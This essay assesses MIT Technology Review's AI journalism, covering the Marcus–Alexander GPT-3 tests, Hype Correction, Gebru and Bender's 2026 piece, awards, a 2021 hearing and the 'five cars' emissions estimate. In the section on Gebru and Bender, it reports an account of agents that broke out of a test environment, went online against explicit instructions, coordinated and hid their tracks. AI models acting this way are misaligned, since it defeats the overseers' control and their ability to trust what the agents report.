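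That year, Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on all six of the essay's prompts. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 in *My Bet*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It passed one prompt by taking the legs off the table and another by saying that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It got half a mark for an answer in which a lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court but knew that this was not normally appropriate. It failed a story about buying a present for Jack, who already has a top, by adding that he would "like a bottom".

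Alexander also thought some of Marcus's prompts were unfair. In an earlier test of GPT-2, Marcus had marked it wrong for continuing "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". But an American writing in English would be unlikely to mention being fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for a program that imitates ordinary writing. Alexander's larger point was that the failures Marcus publicised tended to disappear within a year or two in bigger models of the same kind. He added that Marcus might still be right about what such models lack. The later post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

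Marcus answered Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. A follow-up from Astral Codex Ten (2022) quotes him as agreeing that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up". According to *GPT-4*, an archive page of passages from the blog, he also offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

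Marcus made his fullest defence in a later dispute with the journalist Casey Newton. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he accepted that newer models could answer the published examples, which he presumed were now in their training data. He said that the general weaknesses remained, including in physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and that none had been "remotely robustly solved".

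Training on the published answers could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. When Alexander repeated the GPT-2 tests, he also tried similar problems of his own and found no sign that OpenAI had simply added Marcus's examples to the training data. The rest of the defence is hard to test, because Marcus doesn't say how rarely a model would have to fail before he counted a weakness as solved, and a determined person can probably always find another failure.

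Some of this scepticism came from the magazine itself. A month before the essay, its staff-written news report on the model ran under the headline *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The subheading added a contested forecast that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence".

### The AGI essay and Hype Correction

Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor, stated the sceptical view more boldly in his October 2025 essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He compared belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy theory, arguing that both rest on an idea flexible enough to survive failed predictions and on the promise of a transformation that only believers can see coming.

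Comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory is a stronger criticism of people who keep changing the definition of AGI or the date of its arrival than of the field as a whole. A conspiracy theory usually alleges a secret plot, whereas several large companies openly say they are trying to build AGI. A belief may also be true even if some people hold it for bad reasons.

Hype Correction, a set of articles, followed in December. The magazine's description of the set for an awards entry, also titled *Hype Correction*, presents it as an answer to claims that AI would solve climate change, reach human-level intelligence and free everyone from work. In the lead essay, Heaven argued that large language models were not the whole of AI and that businesses should not expect a quick fix from them. But the set also included Garrison Lovely's *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, in which safety advocates,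 including Russell, explained why a year of disappointing products had not changed their minds.

Other journalists liked the set, which was a finalist for an Online Journalism Award. No safety advocate has written a well-known full rebuttal of it or of the AGI essay. Two years earlier, however, a reader had raised the likely objection with Heaven, in response to an article arguing that researchers should stop testing language models as if they were people. Jeffs (2023) posted the letter, *A Letter to the Editor of MIT Technology Review*, on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about advanced AI. Jeffs accepted that the models lacked basic human abilities but asked, "At what point should we start worrying about AI?" People had once named coding, Go and creative work as feats that should alarm us, then got used to each of them. Jeffs thought concern was the sensible response to a system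 that nobody understood and that kept improving unpredictably.

A good question for any sceptical writer is what result would change their argument, since a writer who cannot name one is in the position Heaven ascribes to believers in AGI. Heaven's own work was more varied than the letter implied. In March 2024 Jeffs added a note calling Heaven's new article, about the surprising abilities of large language models and how little anyone understood them, "a positive evolution".

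### Gebru and Bender on the summer of 2026

The magazine's most recent attack on hype came from two prominent critics of the AI industry outside its staff: Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, who directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington. Bender is also dismissive of safety advocates. She hosts the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Alex Hanna, and the notes to a November 2026 episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, refer to "'AI safety' grifters".

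In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) challenged a series of announcements that the press had reported breathlessly. In April Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's models had then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had also announced mathematical breakthroughs.

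According to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary of the MIT Technology Review piece, Gebru and Bender said security experts blamed the hacking more on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions than on models acting on their own. Mathematicians who were at first impressed by OpenAI's results had later found them less original than they seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had suggested that it used other people's work without proper credit. Gebru and Bender also objected to terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models", which in their view treat a product as if it had a will and so draw attention away from the company that built it.

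The magazine's Japanese edition labelled the article as opinion, and the news site Bianet, which translated it into Turkish, named the two authors and their positions. Internetua's headline called them authors of *MIT Technology Review*, which made them sound like staff.

Two writers on the American left argued the opposite case just before the article appeared, so neither was replying to it. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, called for fear and aggressive regulation. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, criticised those who dismiss warnings about AI as exaggeration that only helps the industry. Phillips described the Hugging Face incident as the work of a swarm of agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that had broken out of a test environment, gone online against explicit instructions, worked together and tried to cover their tracks.

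This account is compatible with the one Gebru and Bender gave. They were right to insist that OpenAI was responsible, but OpenAI's responsibility does not show that its models were harmless or weak.

### The results of November 2026

Later events have weakened the sceptics' claims about what AI can do. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which means multiplying two square tables of numbers, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). For very large tables with n rows and n columns, the work required grows as n to the power 2.25 and cannot grow more slowly. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so the model was not repeating the accepted view. Outside researchers have independently proved the faster method, and the proof checker Lean has verified the exponent.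 In the same month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

None of this clears OpenAI of the complaints about credit for its summer results, but anyone who took those complaints as a sign that AI could not do original mathematics was proved wrong within about two months. Mathematical reasoning can also be removed from Marcus's list of weaknesses, at least as a general failing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 software flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). This supports the substance of Anthropic's claim about Mythos, though it does not compare any model with human experts.

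In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

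Epoch's test covers one small organisation's work, but it is evidence against the claim that AGI has already arrived. It also fits Gebru and Bender's point in September that mathematics and programming suit these models because developers can check the answers and tune the models accordingly. That is a fair explanation of why progress has been so uneven, but it is no reason to discount the proofs, which are correct however the models learned to produce them.

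The sceptics' claims about motive and language have held up better. AI companies profit from sounding powerful, a point that hundreds of mathematicians also made in a joint statement cited by Gebru and Bender. But a financial motive does not make a claim false, and not everyone who raises the alarm has one. Gebru and Bender count engineer Jacob Coxon's warning as part of the summer's hype, but he gave it on leaving Anthropic, so he is unlikely to have been promoting the company.

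Green's *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026) argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, not because it describes AI wrongly. If so, Gebru and Bender's worries about data centres and corporate accountability stand whatever AI turns out to be able to do. They could even grow, since a company whose models can do new mathematics has more power than one that falsely claims they can. But then it is misleading to call the problem hype, which ordinarily means claims that go beyond the evidence.

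## Prizes, citations and use by officials

A jury of journalists chose *MIT Technology Review*'s Hype Correction as one of four finalists for AI reporting by a medium-sized newsroom, according to the Online News Association's *Congratulations to the finalists of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026). The other finalists were Hearst Connecticut Media Group, the San Francisco Chronicle and The Verge. Hearst and The Verge tied for the award, McGregor (2026) reported in *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards*. Hearst won for its work on teenagers' relationships with chatbots, and The Verge for "The Invisible Labor of AI".

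This jury had more reason than most to consider accuracy, because Aspen Digital (2026), a partner in the AI category, described the category as recognising work from April 2025 to March 2026 that "clearly and accurately" describes AI technologies. Screeners pick the semi-finalists, then senior journalists review those entries and meet to choose the finalists and winners. Judges do not discuss entries from their own organisations, which guards against favouritism. However, the Online News Association does not mention any AI researchers among the judges, and a journalist can more easily tell whether an explanation is clear than whether it is right.

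MIT Technology Review wrote the glowing descriptions of its two finalists that appear on the awards site. In its entry for Hype Correction, the magazine called Heaven's lead essay "essential reading" and described its reporters as experts. According to the entry, Michelle Kim, the Tarbell fellow, wrote one of the articles, which argued that AI would not replace lawyers yet and might never do so.

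The second finalist was the energy package *Power Hungry*, which competed with work from WIRED and ProPublica for the Online News Association's technology reporting prize. For the main article, reporters James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart spent six months working out how much energy a chatbot uses to answer one question. In its entry, the magazine claimed that OpenAI and Google had since "validated" the results by releasing figures in line with them. Such agreement would be better evidence than any prize, but the entry includes neither the companies' figures nor the magazine's. Energy use varies a great deal between models and prompts, so a company's figure for its own product might resemble an estimate for another model without confirming it.

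The same article was a finalist in the Reporting category of the 2026 National Magazine Awards, which the American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME) runs with Columbia University's journalism school. It was the only one of the seven finalists about AI, and The Atavist won (ASME, 2026). This was MIT Technology Review's only nomination that year. ASME's *National Magazine Awards 2026 Nominations Announced* (2026) lists four nominations for WIRED and one each for Quanta and The Verge. None of WIRED's nominations was specifically for AI coverage, so the totals are a poor guide to which magazine covers AI better.

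An interactive game about a courtroom algorithm had earlier made the 2020 shortlist for best visualisation, in a category open to newsrooms of every size, according to the Sigma Awards' *Can you make AI fairer than a judge?*. Hao has also received an American Humanist Media Award and a place on the TIME100 AI list, according to a biographical note. These two honours only partly reflect her work for the magazine, as she has since worked for *The Wall Street Journal*, written for *The Atlantic* and published a book.

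### The hearing of March 2021

Two weeks after Hao's Facebook investigation appeared, Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, used it to question Mark Zuckerberg. Two House subcommittees were holding a joint hearing on misinformation on 25 March 2021 with the heads of Facebook, Alphabet and Twitter. According to the official transcript, *Disinformation Nation* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2023), Dingell cited "a recent investigative report" in which a former Facebook researcher described "study after study" linking engagement to polarisation. She did not name the magazine, but her wording closely follows Hao's. *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (Ohlheiser, 2021), the magazine's own account of the hearing, identified the report as Hao's.

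Dingell then reminded Zuckerberg that he himself had said posts tend to get more engagement the more likely they are to break Facebook's rules, and asked him to answer yes or no whether he still believed this. Zuckerberg gave neither answer. He called it "a nuanced topic" and complained that people had said inaccurate things about it that day, without identifying any. He said people did not want to see misinformation or divisive content. They might be more likely to click on it in the short term, he said, but "it is not good for our business or our product or our community".

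Zuckerberg nearly conceded the point about clicks but denied that Facebook had any reason to exploit it. He did not address the researcher's studies, and Dingell's question concerned a claim that Zuckerberg himself had already published in 2018, so the exchange was a weak test of Hao's reporting.

Later in the exchange he said, in Facebook's defense, that the company had cut the time people spent watching viral videos by about 50 million hours a day, which had noticeably reduced engagement. If so, Facebook was willing to give up some engagement, which Hao's article might lead a reader to doubt. But he also said such steps would be better for the business in the long term, so they are compatible with her claim that a desire for growth drove everything the company did.

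Dingell wanted a law that would let regulators and independent researchers examine the algorithms of large platforms, and she asked Zuckerberg whether he opposed one. He favoured more transparency but said it was hard to separate the algorithms from users' private data.

Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, submitted Hao's article for the hearing record. The committee's files contain a printout of it from the day of the hearing. Latta submitted a second article from the magazine, in which Joan Donovan of Harvard's Shorenstein Center drew lessons for social media from the regulation of smoking.

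Members of both parties used Hao's article, which suggests that its use was not merely partisan. Its inclusion in the record is not evidence of its accuracy, however. Latta also submitted a Breitbart News article and letters from Facebook, Google and Twitter defending themselves, and these submissions could not all be accurate.

Senator Chris Coons later drew on the article for more probing written questions to Meta. Hao's biographical note also says that governments cite her work, but it gives no examples and does not distinguish her articles for the magazine from her other work.

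### Counting citations

The Social Science Research Council lists Hao's Facebook article in the citation library of its Just Tech programme. The listing does not show how many researchers have used the article, and even a count of scholarly citations would include papers that cite an article to criticise it. For example, *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 story from the magazine while explaining how a misleading statistic spread.

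### Five cars

The headline on that story, which Hao wrote, claimed that training a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes. The number came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They estimated that one Google project had emitted the equivalent of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times the 126,000 pounds they gave for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

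But the project was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs to find a better one. It started from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Strubell and colleagues, the search took 979 million training steps, while training one Transformer took 300,000, so the search was equivalent to about 3,260 ordinary training runs. By the same method, training one large Transformer emitted 192 pounds, or about 1/650 of a car's lifetime emissions.

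The estimate for the search, 284 tonnes, was itself much too high. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reduced it by a factor of 88, to 3.2 tonnes, using the actual search process and the hardware and data centre on which Google had run it. *Primer* (2021), a paper about a later search, quotes the corrected figure. On that figure, the whole search emitted about 6 per cent as much as one car does in its lifetime.

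The published numbers show roughly where the estimate went wrong. Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. This was almost exactly right, since *Primer* gives 1,360 days, or 32,640 hours. But the chip's power consumption wasn't public, so they calculated emissions for a machine with eight graphics processors instead. They put its running time at 274,120 hours, which is what the search would take if every 300,000 steps needed the 84 hours that such a machine took to train the large Transformer, whereas their TPU figure was based on the smaller version.

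They also assumed a data centre of average efficiency, which adds 58 per cent to the electricity its computers use. Google's data centre added about 10 per cent. That difference explains a factor of only about 1.4, and the two estimates use almost the same figure for emissions per unit of electricity, so the remaining factor of about 60 must come from the energy attributed to the computing.

Most of the numerical error came from the estimate, and Hao could not have known about it in 2019. Strubell and colleagues deserve only mild blame, because they published their assumptions and Google had the data they lacked.

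The headline had a different fault. It presented an unusual search as the training of a single model. The paper contributed to this by listing the search under the heading "Training one model" in its opening table. But the line above it gives the 192 pounds for an ordinary large Transformer, so a careful editor could have seen that the headline described an extreme case. The word "can" made the headline defensible on the evidence then available, but few readers would have guessed that a normal training run emitted thousands of times less.

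The comparison with cars leaves out a benefit of the search. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the search produced a model that matched the Transformer's quality and was about 1.3 times as fast. Other developers could reuse the design, so one search might reduce the emissions of many later training runs.

The people who later repeated the figure are most to blame. According to Luccioni and colleagues, one of the original authors posted the table on Twitter, the post spread widely, and outlets including *MIT Technology Review* and Forbes covered it. People then began to treat five cars' worth of emissions as normal for training an AI model. In April 2025 Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that Google News returned for the search "ChatGPT energy consumption". Nine per cent repeated the claim, four years after Patterson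 and colleagues corrected it. Another doubtful claim, that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search, appeared in 53 per cent.

Strubell co-wrote this later paper, which is partly a defence of her own work. Its section on the five-cars estimate explains at length how others misread it but does not mention that Google's researchers had cut the estimate by a factor of 88.

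By 2025 the five-car figure, which had greatly overstated the emissions of the original search, was too low for many large language models. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma family of models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family. Using the 2019 figure for a car, these are equivalent to about 22 and 199 cars. A journalist who applied the five-car figure to such models in 2025 was therefore probably understating their emissions.

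The magazine has since published a more measured argument from Strubell. Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan (2025) argued in *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small*, an outside opinion piece for *Power Hungry*, that how people handle AI's energy use matters more than its present size. The shortage of data that led to the original error remains. In May 2025, 84 per cent of language model use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, involved models whose developers had disclosed no data that outsiders could use to estimate their environmental impact. O'Donnell and Crownhart had to work around the same secrecy, so their nominated estimates could need a similar correction if the companies release fuller data.
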